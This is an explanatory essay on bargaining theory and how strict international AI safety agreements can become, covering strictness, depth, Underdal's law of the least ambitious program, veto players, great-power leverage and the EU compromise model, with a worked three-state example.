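# How Strict International AI Safety Agreements Become, and Who Decides

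## What makes an AI safety agreement strict

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept shared limits on the development or use of advanced artificial intelligence, or shared oversight of it. States already have many joint texts on AI, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, observed that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles. They also collected researchers' reasons for wanting firmer international rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation between states. Harm from AI can cross borders, and competition between states may lead them to neglect safety.

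Governments want different things from international AI safety rules. One might favor a halt to the largest training runs, another a duty to report them, and a third nothing that slows its own companies down. One tradition in the study of international bargaining holds that an agreement reflects the wishes of the least willing state whose signature the others need, while another holds that it reflects the wishes of the most powerful states. Both traditions were developed to explain bargaining between governments, but private companies build the AI systems under negotiation. Comparing an agreement with what any government or company wanted first requires a measure of how strict the agreement is.

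Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most treaty proposals attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and because inspectors can count computing hardware. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

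### The parts of strictness

Strictness is how much an agreement demands of its parties. It has at least six parts, and each can be weak or strong.

| Part | A weak form | A strong form |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | A duty to report large training runs | A ban on training runs above a threshold |
| Coverage | Civilian projects in a few states | Every state with frontier developers, military projects included |
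| Legal force | A declaration of intent | A ratified treaty |
| Verification | Each state reports on itself | Outside inspectors enter data centers |
| Penalties | None | Automatic loss of access to chips or markets |
| Exit | Withdrawal at any time | Long notice, on grounds that others can contest |

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the legal side of an agreement into obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (how clearly it defines the conduct it requires or forbids) and delegation (how much authority a court, an arbitrator or another third party has to interpret and apply it). Negotiators can change each of these without changing the others. How much the agreement demands is a separate matter, since a declaration with no legal force can contain the same substance as a treaty.

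An agreement can be strict in some ways and very weak in others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no legal authority to anyone outside the parties. A party may also leave once it decides, by its own judgment alone, that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Abbott and colleagues add that the drafters meant this clause as a constraint, because without it states might have claimed an unconditional right to withdraw. Most later arms control agreements copied it word for word. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West commitments on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but not legally binding, because the signatories specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty.

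A precise rule can still be lenient. In an example that Abbott and colleagues credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer, a sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers on that road would normally do 50. Likewise, a compute ceiling set at ten times the largest training run that any developer has planned is exact but doesn't restrict any of those runs.

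The parts also differ in how they affect countries' willingness to join. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared the design of more than 200 global environmental treaties with the number of countries that ratified them. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer countries. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, while provisions for financial or technical assistance and for settling disputes were associated with more ratifications. If that pattern held for AI, a specific numerical limit would deter countries more than inspections would.

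It might not hold. The data include only concluded treaties, and Bernauer and colleagues concede that some of the hardest problems may never lead to one. A negotiation that collapsed over inspections would not be in the data. Inspecting a data center is also more likely to expose military and commercial secrets than measuring a power plant's emissions.

### Depth

A treaty can be strict on every part in the table and still change very little. Such a treaty has little depth, which *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

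Downs and colleagues were arguing with what they call the managerial school, whose best-known members were the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. This school had found that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but disagree that it shows this. States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore only mean that the treaties required little, just as an orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier pieces.

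The US–Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s fit this reading. The SALT interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. It also let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides had already planned.

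Downs and colleagues use a model to explain why deeper agreements are harder to keep. In it, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty, and a treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. A larger cut increases what each state gains when both comply, but it increases the gain from cheating while the other side complies even faster. The only deterrent is a period of punishment in which both states return to high tariffs, and it must last long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. For a 5 percent cut, two periods of punishment are enough. With an interest rate of 5 percent per period, even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs the model assumes, so the more useful finding is the general one that deeper agreements need more enforcement.

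Two nuclear arms treaties look like exceptions because they made large cuts without provisions for enforcement. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and the START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may be less deep than they appear, since the baseline is the behavior of a Soviet system that was collapsing. This is fair as history, but it also shows that any judgment of a treaty's depth depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without it. A critic who may revise that baseline afterwards can explain away almost any deep treaty.

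They suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it as a rough baseline. For AI, the two can lead to opposite conclusions about how strict an agreement is. Suppose states cap training runs at the size of the largest one so far. The cap changes nothing compared with the day of signing, but if developers had been enlarging their runs every year, it would hold them well below that trend within a year or two.

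Depth also affects who joins. Negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution kept rising. Downs and colleagues suggest that states may sometimes have to choose between a small group with deep commitments and a large one with shallow commitments, but they leave open whether this trade-off is real.

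### Decision rules, pivotal parties and reversion points

The agreements a group of states can reach depend on how it makes decisions. Under unanimity, every party has to vote in favor. Under consensus, nobody votes, and a proposal passes if no party formally objects. Under majority rule, a proposal can pass even if some members oppose it, though sometimes it needs a larger majority, such as two-thirds or three-fourths.

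In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz reproduce a count of the decision rules in international environmental regimes. Unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the formal rules but 79 percent of those actually used, while qualified majority voting made up 22 percent on paper and 8 percent in practice. So diplomats who could outvote a colleague mostly keep looking for wording everyone can accept. AI talks might not follow the environmental pattern, but a new treaty would still start from consent because it binds only the states that join it.

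A state can have the right to refuse an agreement without having much power over the outcome. If a small state with no AI industry stays out of a limit on frontier training, the others can go ahead and lose little. A pivotal party is one without which the agreement would fail or be pointless, so it has a veto in practice, whatever the formal rule. The political scientist Arild Underdal first argued that the least enthusiastic party limits what states can agree to, and later narrowed the claim to pivotal parties.

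A large state is not necessarily pivotal to an agreement. Hovi and Sprinz point to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. By that test, the United States was not pivotal. But entry into force is arguably a low bar, because a climate treaty without so large an emitter had already lost much of its purpose. For AI, whether an agreement can achieve its purpose without a state matters more than whether it can enter into force. An agreement to limit frontier training could enter into force without a state that hosts several frontier developers, but its parties would then be restraining themselves while frontier training continued elsewhere.

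A party that can refuse a proposal must still consider what it will get if it does. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes this choice for American school budgets. A school board proposes a budget, voters accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fall-back budget fixed by law takes effect. In Oregon, the formula for the fall-back started from what the district had spent around 1916 and added 6 percent a year. Voters compare the proposal with the fall-back, not with the budget they would like best. The worse the fall-back is for them, the wider the range of proposals they will accept, and the more the board can extract if it alone decides what goes on the ballot. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) calls the fall-back the reversion point, a term still in use.

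In treaty talks, the reversion point is what happens if no agreement is reached. Hovi and Sprinz distinguish two cases. If no agreement exists yet, each state goes back to deciding for itself. If the talks are about changing a rule already in force, the old rule usually continues. This change in the reversion point can move the veto from one side to the other. In 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council that was skeptical of economic sanctions on Iraq could have blocked them. Once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member that supported them could block their removal.

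Exit terms therefore matter more than they appear to, because an existing rule protects its supporters only if other states cannot easily leave it. If a state can leave an AI treaty on three months' notice, its reversion point is still, in effect, each state acting alone.

### An example with three states

Suppose three states, all pivotal, are negotiating a first agreement on AI. In this invented example, strictness runs from 0 (no agreement) to 10. State A prefers 8, B prefers 5 and C prefers 2.

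Each state judges an outcome by its distance from its own preference. If *p* is the preferred strictness and *x* the strictness on offer, the state's loss is |*x* − *p*|. With no agreement *x* is 0 and the loss is *p*. The state therefore accepts any *x* for which |*x* − *p*| is no greater than *p*, that is, any limit from 0 up to 2*p*. (At exactly 2*p* it is indifferent, and the convention here is that an indifferent state signs.)

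| State | Preferred strictness | Loss if there is no agreement | Limits it accepts rather than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | The whole scale, since 2 × 8 is more than 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | Up to 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | Up to 4 |

A proposal of 3 is stricter than C would like, but C would rather sign it than see the talks fail, because the proposal is 1 away from C's preference and having no agreement is 2 away.

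The ranges hold only for this reversion point. If an agreement of strictness 3 were already in force and would remain so if talks failed, C would accept only changes that kept the limit between 1 and 3. C was willing to accept some tightening from 0, but it would now push to loosen the agreement.

Measuring strictness on a single scale is a strong simplification. Hovi and Sprinz note that when one program covers more issues and another regulates more tightly, it may be far from clear which is more ambitious, and the same difficulty arises with the six parts of strictness. The factor of two also rests on an assumption, that a limit one point too strict is as bad as one a point too lax. A government that feared overregulation more than underregulation would not go as far as twice its preferred strictness. If the talks fail, A ends up 8 points from what it wanted and C only 2, but the table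 doesn't show whether a point matters as much to C as it does to A.

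## The view that the least willing state sets the terms

Arild Underdal stated the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 book on how governments managed the fisheries of the North-East Atlantic. The law, as Hovi and Sprinz quote it, applies when states can manage a problem only by agreement among "all significant parties involved" and judge the proposed rule purely on its merits. Underdal wrote that collective action then goes no further than measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

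### Underdal's argument

Underdal assumed that states make most international decisions by negotiating agreements, so a decision usually needs the consent of every state it is meant to bind. He also assumed that governments choose rationally, by comparing the consequences they expect from each option, and that each cares only about its own payoff and is indifferent to other states' gains. He regarded these assumptions as useful simplifications.

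The law follows in a few steps. Suppose that if talks on a new limit fail, each state goes on deciding for itself. A government that cares only about its own payoff will sign if it expects to do at least as well under the limit as without it. As the proposed limit gets stricter, each government reaches a point beyond which it would rather have no agreement. Call that point its ceiling, *m*. A limit *x* gets the consent of all *n* states only if it exceeds nobody's ceiling:

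*x* ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ)

The lowest ceiling belongs to the least enthusiastic state. The others may want a much stricter rule, but their ceilings don't affect the result.

Under the formula, a state that joins the talks lowers the maximum if its own ceiling is below it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The exception is a state whose participation makes the limit more valuable to the others, which can raise the maximum. This could matter for AI, since a government may accept a stricter limit if it also binds a rival.

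The condition that states judge a rule on its own merits excludes payments and trade-offs with other subjects, either of which could get a government to sign a rule stricter than it would otherwise accept. Underdal acknowledged that arguments, side payments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant state. But he thought bargaining still favors the opponents of joint action, because the international system puts the burden of proof on the states that want it and gives most opponents a veto.

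In 1998 he narrowed the claim to pivotal parties, so only their ceilings count.

### The three-state example under unanimity

In the earlier example, A prefers a strictness of 8, B prefers 5 and C prefers 2. C has the lowest ceiling, so an agreement that requires unanimity can be no stricter than C's ceiling of 4.

The cap of 4 doesn't determine which limit the states agree on. They have no reason to stop below 2, because all three prefer 2 to anything weaker. Between 2 and 4 their interests conflict, so the result depends on how they bargain. One state might be able to make a final offer, with the talks failing if any other state refuses. That state would pick the limit it likes best among those the others will sign. Romer and Rosenthal analyzed such offers under majority voting, but the same reasoning applies under unanimity.

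| Who makes the final offer | Limit agreed | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody, and the talks fail | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

If A or B makes the offer, C is no better off than if the talks had failed, and it signs only because, by convention, an indifferent state signs. If A were more cautious, it might offer 3.9.

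People often confuse two claims about the least willing state. The first is that the text will match what that state prefers, which for C is 2. The second is that the text will stay within what it tolerates, which is 4 or less. Underdal's wording supports only the second claim, but Hovi and Sprinz come closer to the first when they compare his law with related theories, describing it as suggesting that the least ambitious actor's position prevails. A treaty set at 4 would disprove the first claim but not the second.

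The two claims give the same answer only if the least willing state refuses anything stricter than it prefers. Their answers are closer if that state fears overregulation more than underregulation. For example, if each point of excess strictness hurt C twice as much as a point of laxity, its ceiling would be 3.

In this example, the cap would stay at 4 if B became keener and preferred 7, but it would rise to 6 if C came to prefer 3. The largest change comes from dropping C. If A and B could make a worthwhile agreement without C, they would settle somewhere between 5 and 8. This assumes they value a limit just as much when C is outside it, which is doubtful if C has a large AI industry. So in this case, whether C is pivotal matters more than how well anyone bargains with it.

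### Four cases the law does not cover

Hovi and Sprinz accept that the law's logic is present in many negotiations but think scholars apply it too widely. They give four reasons.

Some international bodies decide by majority, so the other members can outvote a reluctant one. The United Nations Economic and Social Council decides by simple majority, and so does the General Assembly, except on especially important matters, which need two-thirds. In the International Whaling Commission, a three-fourths majority can change the schedule of whaling rules. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, describes how members adopted a ban on commercial whaling under this rule in 1982, against the opposition of most whaling states. Any state could join the whaling treaty, whether it hunted whales or not.

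A change of voting rule within the European Community gives a cleaner comparison. In the late 1980s, governments were negotiating under unanimity over whether to require catalytic converters in cars, and the talks stalled over small cars because enough countries opposed the requirement. After the switch to majority voting, the members agreed on an ambitious standard, although Hovi and Sprinz mention that other factors helped. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) describes the same change on a larger scale. After the Single European Act brought qualified majority voting into real use from 1987, governments took up hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years.

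These cases are less typical than they may appear. In the earlier count of environmental decision rules from the International Regimes Database, the combined share of consensus and unanimity rises from 47 percent on paper to 79 percent in practice. Consensus accounts for the whole rise, going from 20 to 58 percent, while unanimity falls from 27 to 21 percent. Another 10 percent of the formal rules let members opt out or file an objection, so a majority can adopt a rule without binding the state that lost the vote.

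Consensus gives a reluctant state somewhat less protection in practice than in law, because someone has to object openly, and a government that finds itself alone may decide that objecting isn't worth it. In the 1980s, the European Community negotiated its Large Combustion Plant Directive, on pollution from power stations and other big plants, under unanimity. The United Kingdom was the least ambitious member. Other governments compensated the countries that had sided with it until it stood alone, and it then made concessions and agreed to the directive. This fits Underdal's allowance for side payments and pressure, but it also shows that the payment need not go to the reluctant state.

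The law can also fail when a rule is already in force during the talks. Hovi and Sprinz's example is the convention on trade in endangered species. Adding a species to the list of those banned from commercial trade takes a two-thirds majority, and so does removing one. Once a species is on the list, the states that want the stricter outcome can block its removal with just over a third of the votes.

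Their next, related objection is that Underdal's law assumes every proposal for change would increase cooperation, when some would reduce it. Through the late 1980s, the European Court of Justice made it easier for individuals to enforce Community law in national courts. At a treaty conference in 1996–97, the United Kingdom led a group of governments that wanted to limit the Court's powers. It proposed, among other things, that states should be liable only for grave and manifest breaches of Community law. None of its proposals passed, because treaty changes needed the agreement of every member. The unanimity rule therefore blocked the least ambitious program, and making no change was the more ambitious outcome.

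The last objection is that whoever sets the order of votes can decide the outcome. Hovi and Sprinz support it with a model instead of a historical case, and the model also works with the three states. Suppose A proposes a limit of 3 and C proposes 2, the states vote on one proposal at a time, and each proposal needs all three votes. Every state prefers either limit to no agreement. If the vote on 3 comes first, C rejects it, knowing that A and B will then accept 2 rather than end with nothing. If the vote on 2 comes first, A rejects it and C has to accept 3. This objection probably matters least of the four in practice, since delegations working by consensus don't vote and can usually bring a rejected proposal back.

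### How the veto changes sides

When changing a rule requires unanimity, the state that most wants strictness can keep a strict rule in force on its own. Suppose an accident frightens C into preferring 8, and the three states adopt a limit of 8. C's fear then fades, and it prefers 2 again. A still prefers 8, so it rejects every change and the limit stays there. C could hold the others to 4 when they were negotiating a first agreement, but it can't loosen the existing limit even to 7.

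C can also leave the agreement. It loses 6 points under the rule and would lose only 2 with no agreement, so it would rather leave. It stays only if the harm from leaving, such as lost trade or access to technology, exceeds that 4-point difference. If leaving would do C little harm, and the agreement is pointless without it, the states again have to bargain below C's ceiling of 4. Several of the best cases of the reversal come from the European Union, and Hovi and Sprinz point out that leaving an environmental treaty may well do a state less harm than leaving the EU. A new AI treaty would presumably be more like an environmental treaty.

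Fritz Scharpf, in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), described how badly this can go. He studied programs shared by the West German federal government and the states, along with policy-making in the European Community. In both, the higher level of government could act only if the member governments agreed unanimously or nearly so. His main European example is the Community's farm policy. France wanted an open market for its farmers, while Germany wanted to keep the high prices its own farmers received. The compromise gave both what they wanted, but it led to surpluses because the guaranteed prices were far above world prices and above costs on productive farms. Subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984.

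The German government understood what it had agreed to only when it was too late to get out. Under unanimity, a policy in force continues as long as one member still prefers it, even when circumstances have changed so much that it no longer serves its original purpose. Scharpf adds that members of such a system may fail to agree on a common solution and may also have given up the power to act on their own. He credits Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher with winning significant policy changes by threatening to leave, but few members could make that threat credibly.

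The farm policy is also hard to explain with the law of the least ambitious program in its original form. Decisions had to be unanimous, yet an expensive common policy was adopted, because Germany accepted it partly in exchange for a common market in industrial goods. The states weren't judging farm policy on its own merits, so the condition in Underdal's statement of the law didn't hold.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Only outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo can replace it, and there tend to be fewer of these when there are more veto players and when they disagree more. Veto-player theory therefore implies that existing rules are hard to change, whether they are weak or strict, while Underdal's law implies that agreed rules will be weak.

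In the three-state example, no limit between 2 and 8 can be changed once it is in force, because any increase is bad for C and any decrease is bad for A. B's veto makes no difference, because B's preference lies between theirs and B would accept anything that both A and C would accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The first agreement therefore matters a great deal. If C gets its limit of 2 in the opening round, A can't raise it later unless somebody's preferences change, and if A gets 4, C can't lower it without leaving.

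### Applying the argument to AI

Writers on AI usually invoke the law as a warning about the lowest common denominator. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn that the UN's consensus process could reduce AI rules to that level. Critics had already made the same complaint about the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact, the digital cooperation agreement adopted there. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such talks can signal a willingness to cooperate and prepare the way for further cooperation.

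Others make related arguments that are easy to confuse with this one. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported from an expert meeting that including more stakeholders in scientific assessments of AI risk wins political support but makes the assessments slower and their purpose less clear. This argument concerns how many participants and topics a process can handle, and it would hold even if nobody had a veto. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, Bilel Jamoussi of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, called AI governance "a domain where consensus has proven elusive". He recommended technical standards as the most practical place to start.

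A weak text doesn't show that a reluctant state held back the rest. Showing that would take evidence that other governments were ready to accept something stricter and that a state they couldn't do without refused. The complaint about the Global Digital Compact, as Chatham House reports it, names no such state. The same chapter describes a world in which hardly any government wants strict rules. The United States prefers to shield its companies from regulation, the European Union has shifted from safety toward competitiveness, and the United Kingdom has concentrated on attracting American investment. Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about restricting it. If most governments prefer something like 2, majority voting would produce about the same result, so the need for consensus would not explain the weak text.

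One of Underdal's conditions, the requirement of consent, clearly holds for a new treaty but less clearly for the UN's other work. The General Assembly can decide most matters by simple majority, so when its members work by consensus, they do so by choice. They have a good reason to, because Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI safety are recommendations. If the majority outvoted a country with frontier developers, it would get a stricter text that the country could ignore.

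Some of the UN's work hardly tests this view, because governments don't have to reveal how strict a limit they would accept unless someone proposes a binding one. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from the UN's Geneva AI summit for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing governance initiatives without creating a supranational regulator. AI governance remains largely voluntary and happens mostly at the company level.

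Underdal's restriction to pivotal parties makes a larger difference. Under UN consensus, any member can hold up a text, but few members are pivotal to a limit on frontier training. The United States and China are. Chatham House calls them the dominant powers in AI, far ahead of the rest of the world. If those two agreed on a limit, a third country could keep it out of a UN resolution but could do little to stop them from observing it. The weakness of UN texts is therefore poor evidence of how strict a smaller agreement could be.

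It is hard to say whether the United States or China is the less enthusiastic party. As of March 2026, Chatham House saw no incentive for the United States to constrain its industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home. It also said China could not accept verification that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. So the United States appears to be the obstacle on limits and China on inspections. The law applies only when states can be ranked on a single scale of ambition, and this case has at least two. Each state might veto the part it disliked, leaving an agreement that is weak on both. The two might also trade, with one accepting a limit in return for milder inspections, but then neither would be judging each rule on its own merits.

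The assumption that governments are rational is mostly harmless here, because it requires only that they act on the consequences they expect. But those expectations may be poor. Chatham House thinks that governments still don't understand the costs of failing to govern AI well, and that people in many diplomatic channels are largely unaware of AI's implications. If the limit on how strict an agreement can be depends on such poor information, an accident could quickly raise or lower it. Much of the paper is about how a crisis might lead to coordination that is currently out of reach.

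The weakest assumption for AI is that each state cares only about its own payoff. Chatham House describes the two leading powers as competing for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to treating AI as a zero-sum race but also writes that Washington defines leadership in terms of computing scale and dominance. A government that thinks this way may reject a limit that would leave it better off, because the limit would help its rival more. It may also accept a limit that leaves it worse off, because the limit slows its rival down. The law can account for this if each state's payoff includes its position relative to the other, but then a state's views on AI safety no longer show how strict an agreement it would accept. A government that would happily impose strict rules on its own companies if it could do so without losing ground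 may be the one that refuses to sign.

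## The view that great powers' interests set the terms

Underdal's law applies equally to all pivotal states. A superpower with a ceiling of 4 limits the agreement to 4, and so does a small country with the same ceiling if the others need its signature. A second group of scholars doubts that small countries can hold out for long. Large states can offer or withhold market access, aid and technology, and they can sometimes go ahead without a state that refuses. On this view, an agreement ends up near what the most powerful states want, especially those that care most about the issue.

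### How power works when everyone must consent

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Preferences and Power in the European Community* (1993) that bargaining power comes from needing an agreement less than others do. A government that badly needs an agreement makes concessions, while one that can do nearly as well alone, or with a smaller group of partners, can hold out. This power varies by issue, so a rich country that needs a particular deal may give way to a poorer one that doesn't.

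Moravcsik has more in common with Underdal than this suggests. In an earlier study of the Single European Act, he concluded that bargaining in the European Community converged on the lowest common denominator of its large states, Britain, France and West Germany. Small members could be bought off with side payments, but each large state could in practice veto a major change. Only the threat of exclusion could make a large state accept something it liked less than the status quo. Britain, the least enthusiastic of the three, faced the prospect that France and West Germany would go ahead in a smaller group without it. Moravcsik's view is therefore close to Underdal's law, except that only a few states are pivotal and the threat of exclusion can make one of them accept more than it otherwise would.

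In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner asked which agreement states choose when several would leave all of them better off. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements from which no state can gain unless another loses. Krasner argued that governments negotiating over global communications mostly disagreed about which point on this frontier to choose, and that their relative power explained the results. For example, no state could settle the allocation of radio frequencies alone, so governments created common rules and changed them as power shifted among them.

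In the three-state example, every limit from 2 to 8 is on the frontier, but C's ceiling narrows the range to between 2 and 4. Krasner's view implies that the stronger side gets its way within that range. He thought a powerful state could decide who takes part, set rules such as who moves first, or change the other side's payoffs. If A could reward C for signing or punish it for refusing, C's ceiling would rise and A could get a limit above 4.

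In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argued that states sometimes join agreements that leave them worse off than before the talks began. When powerful states can go ahead by themselves, a reluctant state can no longer keep the status quo and has to choose between joining and being left out. One of his main cases is Mexico's decision to join the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada already had a free trade agreement with the United States, so Mexico risked losing American trade and investment if it stayed outside.

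Suppose A and B adopt a limit of 6 without C, and C would lose 5 points by staying outside, through lost trade and lost access to chips. C would lose 4 points by joining, because 6 is 4 away from its preference, so it joins. It would have lost only 2 points if nobody had made an agreement. The highest limit C would accept has risen from 4 to 7.

C still signs nothing above its ceiling, as a defender of Underdal could point out, but A and B raised that ceiling, so it is hard to say that C sets the terms. Gruber's argument is also limited, because A and B can credibly threaten to go ahead without C only if the agreement is worth having without it. If C is pivotal, the threat is a bluff unless they can hurt C in some other way. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credited Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power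 considerations suggest they should stay out, but disagreed with his explanation for the growing number and strength of those institutions.

### Evidence from trade and regulation

World trade talks are a useful test because they run on consensus among countries of very unequal size. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Bargaining within the rules produced roughly symmetrical results that benefited every state, while leverage from outside the rules produced lopsided results that could leave some states worse off. Governments launched rounds of talks within the rules but used outside leverage to close them, which was when they made binding law. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda, and Steinberg thinks the consensus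 rule survived because it gave them information they could use to set it. He called the system "organized hypocrisy" because it upheld the principle of sovereign equality while power decided the results.

The end of the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, shows how this worked. According to *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009), American and European negotiators agreed in 1991 on a plan they initially called "the power play". Both would leave the original GATT, ending their duty to give all its members their most favorable tariffs, and sign a new GATT with the same substance. Under the new one, they would offer those tariffs only to countries that accepted every multilateral WTO agreement. Most developing countries had previously refused several of these agreements, but now had to accept them or risk losing access to the world's two largest markets.

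The United States and the European Community could not repeat this power play. After 1995, developing countries took joint positions on bundles of issues, which made it harder for a rich country to split them with a good offer on a single subject. Meanwhile, the two powers signed many bilateral and regional trade deals that guaranteed partners their most favorable tariffs whatever happened at the WTO. Steinberg argues that this removed the threat behind the power play. In the next round of talks, the Doha Round, developing countries could effectively veto a deal, but they could not force rich countries to give them what they wanted.

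The trade record therefore fits the great-power account in 1991 and Underdal's law after that. The WTO formally decided by consensus throughout, but developing countries came to have much less to lose by refusing, and they became better at refusing together.

Daniel Drezner goes further in *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarized for Cato Unbound (2007). He argues that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules on any issue. He measures power by market size, so in 2007 the great powers were the United States and the European Union. Whether they agree depends on their adjustment costs, the domestic burden of changing existing rules.

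After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the European Union both wanted stricter financial standards. Such standards were costly for financial sectors in developing countries, so the two powers worked mainly through small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum. They disagreed on genetically modified food, neither could change the other's position, and the rest of the world split between two sets of rules. Drezner also describes how powerful states go forum-shopping, moving an issue out of an organization where weaker states can block them. When the International Telecommunication Union was an obstacle on internet governance, the United States and the European Union created a separate body, ICANN, to handle it.

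Access to medicines is the case that fits this view least well. In 2001 health campaigners appeared to win a WTO declaration that gave countries more flexibility over drug patents. Drezner replies that the effect faded because the two powers narrowed the exception and the United States signed bilateral trade deals with tougher patent terms. In a response summarized in Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be?*, Ann Florini argued instead that corporations had put intellectual property on the agenda and that small states and civil society groups eventually determined effective policy.

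Drezner's claim could become circular if analysts inferred, whenever a rule failed, that the great powers had never really agreed. But he does commit himself on some problems. In a later post for Cato Unbound (2007), he named global warming and pandemic prevention as issues without a great-power agreement.

For AI, the account's predictions depend on how one measures power. The European Union is a great power by market size, but its AI developers are far less capable than those of the United States and China. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, uses a measure closer to developers' capability. He thinks most international AI agreements would be a farce without the United States, because it builds most frontier models and controls much of the supply chain for computing power. He also thinks middle powers have no leverage over the United States and China, the two countries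 they want to constrain.

Leicht also doubts that most governments care enough to bargain hard. One American export framework sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers. Leicht would have expected threats, counteroffers and top-level meetings, and took the muted response as evidence that diplomats were unaware of what was happening in AI. If he is right, these governments were not using even the little power they had over AI rules.

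### The compromise formula

Researchers on European Union lawmaking have turned power and intensity into a formula, often called the compromise model. Christopher Achen set out the reasoning in *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book in which he and other scholars tested rival bargaining models on dozens of EU legislative proposals. The formula predicts that the outcome will be a weighted average of what the states want:

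outcome = sum of (power × intensity × position) / sum of (power × intensity)

In the book's tests, this simple average generally predicted outcomes better than models built on the formal voting procedure. The table applies the average to the three states, with invented values for power and intensity.

| State | Position | Power | Intensity | Weight (power × intensity) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
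| A | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | | | | 4.9 | 21.2 |

The predicted strictness is 21.2 / 4.9, or about 4.3. A cares most, but it has so little power that its weight is less than half of B's.

Suppose an AI incident alarms B and doubles B's intensity to 0.8. The result rises only to about 4.5, because B's position of 5 was already close to the average. If B also comes to prefer 8, the result is about 6.3. In this example, the change in B's position affects the result much more than the change in its intensity.

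All three results are above C's ceiling of 4, so the formula predicts texts that C would veto. It differs from Underdal's law, which treats C's opposition as a limit on the outcome rather than as one factor to be weighed.

The formula can leave out vetoes because it assumes that failed talks would be very bad for everyone. Achen showed that, under this assumption, the formula approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model in which the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. The assumption is plausible for EU governments, which have to keep making laws together, but it fits C poorly, since C would lose 2 points whether talks failed or produced an agreement at 4. Using the formula for a first AI treaty therefore assumes that every important state badly wants to avoid failure.

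The accounts coincide when the least willing party is a great power. If C's power were 8 instead of 4, the formula would give about 3.7, which C would accept. They also nearly coincide when C is so weak that the others can do without it. The formula for A and B alone gives about 5.9, within the range of 5 to 8 that they would negotiate between themselves. The accounts conflict mainly over states that the others need but that have too little power to bring the average down to a level those states would accept.

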